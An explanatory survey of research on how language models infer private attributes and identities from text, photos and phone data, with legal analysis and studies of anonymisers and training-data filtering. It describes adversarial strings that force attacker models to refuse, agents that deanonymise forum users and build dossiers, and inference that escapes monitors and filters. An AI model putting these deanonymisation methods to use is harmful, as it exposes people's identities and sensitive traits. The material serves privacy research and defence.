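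Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, the reader named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after the Azure tool. For users whose label was only a country, it still named the right country 46.1% of the time. Staab and colleagues explain that specific references are easier to find and remove. Guessing probably helps too, since an unknown Reddit user is likely to be from the United States. They saw a similar pattern with sex. In one type of case, the anonymiser had removed every reference to the author being a woman, but the reader still guessed correctly because the post was about shades of lipstick. Only changing the subject of the post would prevent the guess, and it is hard to say whether such a text counts as anonymous.

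Rewriting also preserved the text better than masking did. In one study, 50 participants rated the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated the versions masked by Azure 0.38 and 0.47. Repeated rewriting lowered the score for preserving meaning from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Each round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

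Other researchers could not check these results on the same data, because publishing labelled Reddit profiles would itself expose people. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, therefore built a substitute called SynthPAI. They wrote 300 fictional profiles with GPT-4's help and had language models play these people in 103 discussion threads, which produced 7,823 comments. Human judges could hardly tell the comments from real ones (51.9% correct, where guessing gives 50%). The true attributes are known from the profiles, which removes the doubt about the human labels. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time, the best result among 18 models, and still got about half of the locations right after the Azure tool had anonymised the comments. The lower accuracy before anonymisation makes sense, since Yukhymenko and colleagues had told the simulated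 users not to state their attributes outright.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) describes TRACE-RPS, a defence that combines a rewriter with a way of making the attacker's model refuse. The rewriter, TRACE, extends the 2024 loop. It marks the words a model attends to most when inferring an attribute and has the model write out its inference step by step, so that the anonymiser can break each step. On SynthPAI, with GPT-4o as both attacker and rewriter, the attacker's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 41.90% with the older loop and to 33.93% with TRACE. On another synthetic dataset, the same models gave similar accuracy with the two methods (25.71% and 26.67%), so a strong rewriter may gain little from the extra guidance.

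TRACE preserves somewhat less meaning. A language model that graded the rewritten texts scored TRACE at 86.65% in one setting and 80.83% in another, compared with 88.29% and 91.66% for the older loop. In one example from the paper, the writer describes a teenage passion for James Bond and imagines himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. After TRACE, the writer is "a person in a city" who liked famous movies, and the text no longer mentions Bond. The reader model then wrongly guessed that the author was female. Yan and colleagues count this as a success, although it is the kind of confident error that Duong and colleagues warn about.

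With Llama 2 13B as the reader, TRACE cut accuracy on location from 73.61% to 6.94%, but on gender only from 79.25% to 52.83%. Random guessing would score about 50% on gender, so TRACE may have removed nearly all the usable information about it. Yan and colleagues instead take the gender result as a sign that anonymisation is not enough for attributes with few options.

The other half of the system, RPS, adds a short string to the user's post that makes a model decline to answer questions about the author. Finding the string requires access to the model's token probabilities, so Yan and colleagues tested RPS only on open models. RPS alone cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 53.71% to 1.71%, and with TRACE it kept every open model in the main comparison below 5%. An attacker can still guess after a refusal, however, and when Yan and colleagues credited each refusal with the success rate of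 a random guess, the combined system's figures rose to between 13% and 16%. RPS is also fragile, because it leaves the clues in the post, where anyone who removes the added string can read them again. When the attacker cut some characters off the end of each post, Llama 2 7B's accuracy went back up to 27.43%. When another model cleaned the posts first, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.90%.

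Rewriting everything may not be necessary. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) traced each inference back to the posts behind it. For 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments between them, the posts that GPT-4o cited for a user's age or sex typically made up about 3% of the user's history. Removing those posts reduced the model's accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. A warning tool could therefore point users to a small share of their posts. It would not catch everything, because people often reveal the same fact in several places, and a reader may still infer it from the posts that remain.

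If any of these rewriters runs on a company's servers, the user has to send the private text to a third party first. Staab and colleagues found that open models that people can run themselves also beat the Azure tool, and *GRASP* (2026) trains a single small model to anonymise text locally and check its own output. A text that was safe from GPT-4 in 2024 may not be safe from a later model, and nobody can withdraw a post that others have copied. Hiding a writer's attributes also does not necessarily hide their identity. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), paraphrasing by AI only partly prevents current models from naming a text's author.

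### Assistants that give their users away

The newest results concern text that models write on a person's behalf. Personal assistants now remember facts about their users and send messages to hotels, restaurants and colleagues. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipient of such a message could infer something sensitive that the task did not require. The study gave five current models the memories of ten fictional users. Each memory mixed ordinary facts with three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models then had to answer a routine request, such as one about a hotel booking.

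Huang and colleagues checked the replies in two ways. They searched for words from a list for each attribute, such as "diabetes", "diabetic" and "T1D", and they had a second model read only the reply and guess what was private about the sender. To account for guessing, they repeated each test with the sensitive records left out of the memory and subtracted the cases in which the second model still named the attribute. The table shows the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare.

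| Model | Cases where a reply contained a listed word | Cases where the reader's first guess was right, less the control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The word list detected no leaks in GPT-6.1-Sol's replies. But a word list cannot catch clues such as a request for a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, an example Huang and colleagues report from the models' replies in general. The leak rates somewhat overstate the risk of sending a single message, because the researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. However, someone who relies on an assistant every day sends far more than five messages.

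With more reasoning, the models named the attribute much less often but still left clues to it. Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol named the attribute in 18.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.9% at high effort, while the reader's success rate fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. With the privacy instruction in place, Huang and colleagues also tried deleting the attribute's name from the memory records and leaving the details, but this lowered the reader's success rate only from 21.0% to 20.6%.

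The clues mostly came from requests that the assistant added to be helpful. Different wording could make some of these harmless. For example, an assistant can ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. Huang and colleagues also suggest passing replies through a rewriter like the ones above, or giving the assistant only the memories that a task needs, but they did not test either.

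### Legal standards for identity and inference

Under the privacy rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals, insurers and their contractors may share health data without the rule's usual restrictions once they have de-identified it. They can choose between two standards for de-identification, one based on a list and the other on a judgement.

The first, Safe Harbor, requires the data holder to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, all dates more precise than a year, and most places smaller than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. These removals block the match on birth date, gender and ZIP code that Sweeney used. Sex and most occupations are not on the list. Safe Harbor goes beyond a pure list in two respects. The last item covers any other unique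 identifying characteristic, and the data holder must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. The government's guidance illustrates the second condition with a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University".

Under the second standard, Expert Determination, someone with statistical training must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. The expert must consider what the likely recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. This is closer to testing a text against a strong reader, as Staab and colleagues do. It can also permit more detail where the risk is low. But the rule sets no number for "very small", two experts may disagree, and an opinion can go out of date. Some experts therefore put an expiry date on their findings, which is sensible because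 language models keep getting better at using background knowledge. Safe Harbor is cheaper and easier to audit, but the details that identify someone in free text may not belong to any of its listed types.

Both standards concern whether a reader can identify the patient. They don't cover sensitive conclusions about someone whose name is already known, or what people post on Reddit. European law covers more of these cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveals matters such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of several exceptions applies.

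In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided, in case C-184/20, that the legal protection for sensitive data extends to facts that a reader can only infer. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can often tell the partner's sex from the name, which is not sensitive in itself, and so infer the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data which can indirectly reveal such a fact counts as processing sensitive data. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, it applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy medicines. These orders are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else, so the inference doesn't have to be certain.

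If a language model can infer religion or illness from ordinary posts, much ordinary text might qualify as sensitive, and a forum or search engine could hardly operate under rules meant for medical files. The court has not said how probable an inference must be. Still, on the court's reasoning, a message asking a hotel for a fridge for someone's medication would probably count as health data, and a filter using a word list for "diabetes" would miss it.

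More recent changes concern when data counts as personal at all. In September 2025, in case C-413/23 P, the court considered written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consulting firm under code numbers instead of names. It held that such data is personal for a recipient only if the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people who wrote them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. A leaked draft would also have limited the strict rules to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, undoing the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left that out of its published proposal. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data because it would narrow the law's protection.

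## Identifying people from posts, photographs and phone data

Whether someone can realistically identify a person depends largely on how much money and time the attempt takes, and the preamble to the GDPR lists both among the factors to consider. In 2026, four groups of researchers examined what AI can find out with little effort from pseudonymous posts, public information about named volunteers, photographs, and the contents of people's phones. In each case, models reached conclusions that no single source stated.

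### Practical obscurity

Most people leave public traces, such as an old forum post, a name on a list of prize winners or a friend's holiday photo. Until recently, hardly anyone would have spent days collecting an ordinary person's traces, which gave people a kind of privacy that lawyers call practical obscurity. The phrase comes from a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record, even though much of the same information might have been in public courthouse files.

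European law has protected obscurity too. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The court was concerned that a search engine can interfere with privacy by gathering facts that are already public. The remedy depended on a string, because it covered only searches for the man's name. The notice stayed on the newspaper's website, and a search for other details could still find it.

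Under the mosaic theory, a related idea in American courts, long-term tracking of someone's movements can count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if any passer-by could have seen each movement. But the amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect people from a stalker or an employer.

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) predicted that this protection would weaken. The essay compares two jobs for a private detective. Surveillance records where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while spying records what was said in their conversations. The internet had made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed human labour.

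### Pseudonymous accounts

It is hard to test whether a model can identify people who post under invented names, because researchers can't check a guess about someone who is truly anonymous, and exposing that person would do harm. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) therefore created cases with known answers. For some tests, they chose users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model deleted the links, names, usernames and other direct identifiers, which are what a string filter would look for, and the researchers tested whether AI could still match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages. For other tests, they split a Reddit user's comments into two sets and treated these as separate accounts.

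In one test, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly (a recall of 67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision was 72% to 90%. A year earlier, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) described a system that could collect personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts, but according to Lermen and colleagues, its evaluation relied on manual LinkedIn searches to connect those attributes to real people.

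Lermen and colleagues also compared language models with an older method. In the 2000s, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Lermen and colleagues adapted this method to compare attributes such as employers, schools and cities, giving more weight to rare ones. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A system can raise its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, so the table gives recall at two levels of precision.

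| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of AI-written summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a reasoning model choosing among candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Forum comments rarely contain tidy lists of employers and schools, which puts the older method at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison gave both methods the same film ratings, which a language model had extracted from Reddit comments. At 99% precision, the older method found nobody and the new one found 2.8% of users. For 48% of users, the two sets of comments had only one film in common. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for these users to 48.1% for those with ten or more shared films. When Lermen and colleagues instead split users' histories by date, with a year's gap between the halves, their best system linked a third of 5,000 users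 at 99% precision.

Some of these forums may have been in the models' training data. More reasoning raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, which suggests that memorization alone doesn't explain the results.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding, so recall would probably be lower for careful users. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts. Even if it does, precision would fall, because there would be fewer right guesses for the same number of wrong ones. Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match among the candidates at all. Call that share $\pi$. Suppose the system names the right person for a fraction $r$ of the accounts with a match and the wrong person for a fraction $w$ of them, and names somebody for a fraction $f$ of the accounts without a match. Then

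$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+\pi w+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A system with $r$ = 50%, $w$ = 2% and $f$ = 3% has a precision of 96% if every account has a match, 63% if one in ten does, and 14% if one in a hundred does. If someone ran this system on a whole forum to find a few people, most of the matches it returned would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues report that their systems could still identify about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This result is less secure than the others. By the formula, it requires $f$ to be below about one in a million, but the researchers had only 5,000 accounts without a match to measure it on. The system must have made no false matches among them, since even one would have reduced the precision to about 4%. But if $f$ were actually one in 10,000, a test on 5,000 accounts would still produce no false matches more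 often than not. The researchers warn that the estimate varies a lot when matches are rare. They also extrapolate to a pool of a million candidates, where they expect about 35% recall at 90% precision, and describe this as a coarse estimate.

Lermen and colleagues ran one test on people whose identities they did not know. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Another researcher, Li, had already matched 6 of 24 scientists to their published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged 9 of the 11 identifications to be correct, but nobody could confirm the matches.

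*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the exercise to all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, including those with workers and creative professionals, and found 43 matches (3.4%) after several rounds of checking. The much lower rate is unsurprising, since anyone can search for the published projects that scientists describe. These matches also could not be checked against known identities, so the study then built 822 synthetic interviews based on people whose identities were known.

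Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this use of their models. Each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, so a monitor would have to consider the steps together. The refusals in one of the Reddit tests support their view. A model declined to summarise 83 users' comments because the content was inappropriate, not because someone was trying to identify the writers.

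### Dossiers on named volunteers

Paleka and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of pseudonymous accounts, started with people whose names they knew. They built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study, that the agent started from a name and enough information to exclude other people with that name, and that its sources included paid databases and services that search data from past leaks.

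About 140 people agreed to take part, and 89 read their whole dossier and rated it. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and 27% considered the potential harm from disclosure high.

Some of the most sensitive findings came from combining sources. Paleka and colleagues describe a dossier in which the overlapping dates of two relationships revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden. In another dossier, the agent worked out a home address from an abbreviation in the family's email domain. A filter could search the agent's output for street addresses, but there is no text pattern it could use to detect that the output reveals an affair.

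The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. The study's professional investigators charged an average of $72 an hour, so that work would cost $2,160. But few people know how long such work takes, so the estimate mainly reflects how thorough the dossiers seemed to their subjects.

The comparison with professionals is better evidence. According to Antipov, three private investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, including questions about their family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. After about four hours, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched their score for $16, about one-eighteenth of the cost. With an average budget of $70, it reached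 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had.

Seven people is a small sample, and the conditions favoured the agent, since investigators normally also interview witnesses and visit places. The investigators might have answered more questions with more time. Still, the agent would have to perform many times worse on other people before hiring a professional became cheaper for online work.

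The dossiers also contained mistakes, and nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one. In a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and about another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. The 97% and 3% figures are compatible because each dossier contains many claims. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 independent claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim.

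In one case, the agent mistook a family's cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. In another, it accused a volunteer without basis of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, 13% of the false claims that the study assessed could have caused serious harm. A reader who finds that most of a dossier is right has little reason to doubt the rest, and the subject may never see the dossier.

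One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information online. The decoys included a changed birth year and home town, slightly altered internship dates, and an acknowledgement in a paper thanking an invented girlfriend. The agent reported that the person was deliberately obscuring some details. The acknowledgement was the only decoy that had any effect, and it raised the cost by just 5%. This was a single test, but it suggests that a few false details won't protect someone whose true details are already in many places.

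### Photographs without location metadata

A phone can store a photograph's coordinates, time and camera model in the image file as EXIF metadata. This metadata is easy to delete, and many social networks delete it when a user uploads a picture, but the picture itself can still show where it was taken. If the tenant from the Edinburgh note posted a photograph of the view from the kitchen window, the castle could be visible even if the coordinates had been deleted.

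Deleting a photo's metadata is therefore like deleting listed words from a text. It still stops people from reading the exact coordinates in the file, which matters when the picture itself gives few clues to the location, as with a plain wall or a sofa.

*Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International with researchers from three universities, examined how well vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can work out where a photograph was taken. The report concludes that they can do so with striking speed and accuracy, even without GPS metadata. It warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them), and notes that social media companies could profit from inferred locations. It also recognises legitimate uses, such as investigative journalism. Outsiders can't easily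 examine how a commercial model infers a location, so users can't easily tell which detail to crop out.

Whether a location guess counts as accurate depends on the distance threshold. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy risks in images, measures the distance between a model's guess and the true coordinates, using thresholds of 0.5 km for a block, 1 km for a street, 5 km for a neighbourhood, 10 km for a city and 100 km for a region. It counts any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure. A 10 km radius covers about 314 square kilometres, 400 times the area covered by a 0.5 km radius. An advertiser could use a guess that is 8 km off to identify the city someone lives in, but it would be of little use to a stalker trying to find that person's home.

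The choice of images also affects the results. *VeilLens* uses 500 street scenes from 18 European cities, recorded from vehicles, and 200 street-level images from around the world. *Where on Earth?* (2025), another test of the same ability, removes the EXIF data from its images and records visual clues such as road markings, sign styles and vegetation. Street scenes contain many such clues. A model that does well on street scenes could do much worse on indoor photographs, so these results probably overstate the risk of posting an average family photo.

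A face can also connect a picture with a person. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face match and finds possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. Such a tool would identify a stranger and run the kind of search that Paleka and colleagues tested.

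### What a phone app can infer

Phone apps ask for access to photos, contacts, the calendar and location, and users tend to think about the data itself. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) examines what a language model could infer from that data. The researchers built an app called Priva-See, which 465 adults in the United States installed on their own phones for $15.

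The app could read up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photographs, and the phone's current location but not its earlier ones. It sent this data to two open Llama models on the researchers' own servers. The models produced five inferences about each participant in under three minutes on average, and the participants rated how accurate each inference was.

| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
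|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Many inferences were sensitive. About 17% concerned money, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health. Some came from unremarkable entries. The model correctly inferred that the participant or someone close to them had a child with special needs because the contacts included a speech therapist and a physical therapist. A calendar entry for an ultrasound revealed the pregnancy of a sister-in-law, who had not installed the app or agreed to anything.

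Other inferences required little more than reading the text. The model inferred that one participant had ADHD from calendar entries that named the medicine, which a list of drug names would have caught. Another inference repeated an insurance policy number. A string filter on the phone would therefore have prevented some of the harm, but its designers would have had no reason to make it remove "speech therapist".

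Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which large data brokers were right about people's gender and age group only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favours Priva-See, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, whereas Priva-See selected the inferences that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Nearly a quarter of its inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", which is easier to get right. About a quarter concerned location, which the app had permission to read. Their study also has no baseline for guessing, so it is unclear how many of the vaguer claims would have been right for almost anybody.

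However, the models were open ones from 2024, and the app used only a small part of the data on each phone. Radway and colleagues expect that a large company could do better, which seems likely.

The most common type of error, a third of the total, was a wrong assumption about income, such as that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. The sample probably made this error more common, since 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. Other errors were close to the truth. The model had the wrong date or time in 18.7% of cases and the wrong person in 11.9%. For example, it concluded from photographs that one participant rode or owned a horse when the rider was the participant's daughter, a mistake an advertiser might still find useful.

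Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about the consequences of an error. One participant with little money, for example, did not want the tax authority or a burglar to think they had more. When an accurate inference made participants uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was private.

Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each type of data with a social media company. Comfort fell for all four types, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. The drop was largest among people who had received accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable. At the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data.

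Participants stated these intentions at the end of a privacy study, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the inferences. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, although the participants were about as concerned about privacy as those in earlier studies.

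### Proposed responses and the evidence for them

Radway and colleagues want phones to explain the consequences of a permission when an app asks for it. Android doesn't require apps to give a reason in the request. Apple's iOS requires one but has few rules about its content, so developers mostly describe the benefits. A better notice might add that the company could work out where the user lives and works. The researchers also propose that the phone itself flag sensitive new photos and record which photos an app has opened. Apple's current log shows only that an app used the photo library.

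The evidence for such notices is indirect. In a study that took about half an hour, participants became more cautious after reading five inferences about their own lives and the model's reasons for them. A general sentence in a pop-up would probably have less effect, especially once people had seen it many times. Radway and colleagues also suggest letting users preview inferences before granting a permission, which is much closer to what they tested. Neither measure protects the sister-in-law, because the phone's owner still makes the decision.

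Lermen and colleagues suggest that online platforms limit how much user data a program can download, detect automated collection, and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures, but their results give some idea of what to expect. Matching 987 people against 89,000 accounts requires the text of all those accounts, so limits on bulk access would make such a search harder. They would protect a single target less, because the agent that identified 67% of Hacker News users worked on one profile at a time through ordinary web searches. The limits also would not affect copies that others have already made.

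Even a limited leak could do damage. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and still 55.2% with 89,000, so withholding a large pool of candidates would give little protection against a collector who already has a small, relevant one. In the film results, users with more shared films were much easier to identify, so hiding or deleting old posts by default might help, although it would also remove much of what makes a forum worth reading.

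AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify or profile people. 爱范儿 reports that 42% of participants in the profiling study thought assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, while 14% thought they should usually help. The study's researchers also want companies to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as they do for cyberattacks. *Where on Earth?* proposes teaching models when to decline requests for a precise location. Refusal could stop a casual user who asks outright, but it has the weakness that Lermen and colleagues describe, and it would sometimes obstruct journalists and people checking who their date is.

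Usage policies are also hard to enforce on downloaded models. Radway and colleagues want model providers to prohibit intrusive inferences explicitly, since existing rules mostly concern consent to use the raw data, and an app like Priva-See has that consent. But Priva-See ran on downloaded models on a university's computers, where no provider could see the requests. A company that wanted to ignore such a rule could also run downloaded models on its own computers.

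The remaining option is the law, which can apply to whoever does the profiling, whatever tools they use. Paleka and colleagues argue that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. In Europe, the GDPR already covers personal data that is public, but it exempts purely personal activity, which might include looking up a former partner. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability for working out where photos were taken, and calls for a harmonised approach to risk. As costs fall, the law may cover more cases without new legislation. If identifying the writer of a text costs $4, more recipients can realistically do it, so more supposedly anonymous text becomes personal data under the court's 2025 test.

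None of the four studies tested a legal limit, and past enforcement has had mixed results. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Gravy Analytics, which had collected and sold location data without proper consent. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In January 2025, the commission finalised an order barring the company from selling such sensitive data. That same month, news broke that hackers had stolen terabytes of the company's location data, which the order could not recover.

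## Knowledge removed from training data and inferred again

To keep a model from learning a fact, a developer can delete the documents that state it before training. The deletion fails if the model can infer the fact from the remaining documents, as readers of the Edinburgh note could infer the city without seeing its name. In small experiments, models have inferred facts that no training document stated, but in larger ones, deleting the documents about a subject has left models with little knowledge of it.

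### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on 25,225 short statements about these codes. Nearly all gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 km away. None gave a coded city's real name, country or food.

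One statement puts City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers had rounded the distances and added random errors of up to 200 km, so the statement fits Paris, but also Halifax in Canada and Bamako in Mali. Another statement puts the city at 11,800 km from Santiago in Chile. That rules out Halifax and Bamako, which are both less than 9,000 km from Santiago, but not London or Brussels. It takes many more statements to average out the errors and single out Paris.

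After training, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which city the code stood for, with no distances in the prompt, and it named the right city 56% of the time. When they asked for a common food in the coded city and offered five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, the model gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

A model might say "Paris" because Paris is famous, so for open questions the researchers measured how often the model named each city regardless of which code they asked about. A model that had learned the five city names, but not which code belonged to which city, would score 20%. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the results with the model's answers before fine-tuning.

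The models did benefit from a city's fame, however. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56% is weak evidence of how models would perform on obscure ones.

### Five tasks and their results

Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is not in the prompt (the model's "context") when the model answers. Treutlein and colleagues tested it on five tasks.

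| Task | Evidence in training | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions | The city behind a code | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Above the baseline, but low accuracy |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The formula | Correct for most simple formulas |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, but above the baseline |
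| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task spread the evidence thinly, with one flip in each training document. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

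Results for similar problems varied a lot. GPT-3.5 gave the right formula for "subtract 1" about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned "add 5". The researchers tested GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out functions because of the cost, and it beat GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so the improvement was in the inference. Llama 3, which they tested only on parity, also beat the baseline.

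### Why a document filter misses the conclusion

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model then did no better than the baseline on locations, coins and parity. Fine-tuning had the advantage of more data, with about 5,000 statements per city. The researchers also did not let the model write out its working, and a current model that could do so would probably do far better. Still, the result suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the answers during training and were not recalling the statements and combining them when asked.

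When the evidence is in a prompt, a monitor can read it alongside the answer and any reasoning the model writes down. If the model learned the evidence in training, however, that evidence is somewhere in its parameters, and the conclusion may not appear in writing until a user asks for it.

A filter that inspects training documents one at a time would also miss this information. Each of the thousands of statements, such as the distance to Sydney, is harmless and fits several cities, so a semantic classifier would pass them all, as a word list would. To catch the combination, a developer would have to find out what a model could infer from the whole collection, which may require training one on it. Deleting every mention of "City 50337" would work, but only a developer who already knew what the code stood for would think of it. The mixture task has no such code to search for.

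Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex reasoning. The training sets in their experiments were also almost all evidence, whereas real clues are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

Later work has found broader inferences. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models trained to choose the risky option could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts how a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in that century. Models can also draw false conclusions this way. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) and traced correct inferences and invented facts to the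 same mechanism. The model associates two things that occur together in training, and the resulting inference is sound only if they are causally related.

### What filtering does remove

O'Brien and colleagues tested deletion on ordinary training data by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. They filtered the data with a word list and a classifier. A language model compiled the word list from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which included harmless documents from neighbouring fields.

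The researchers measured the loss of knowledge with a standard test that has four options per question. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, they also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall drop in performance on unrelated material, which included 53 other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

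The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of other safeguards. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a subject, lowered test scores about as much at first. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly reversed that drop, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with earlier safeguards.

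Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers supplied the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter had removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could have searched too. They also see a possible benefit, since a company that runs its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material. Circuit breaking impaired the use of supplied passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack in the study.

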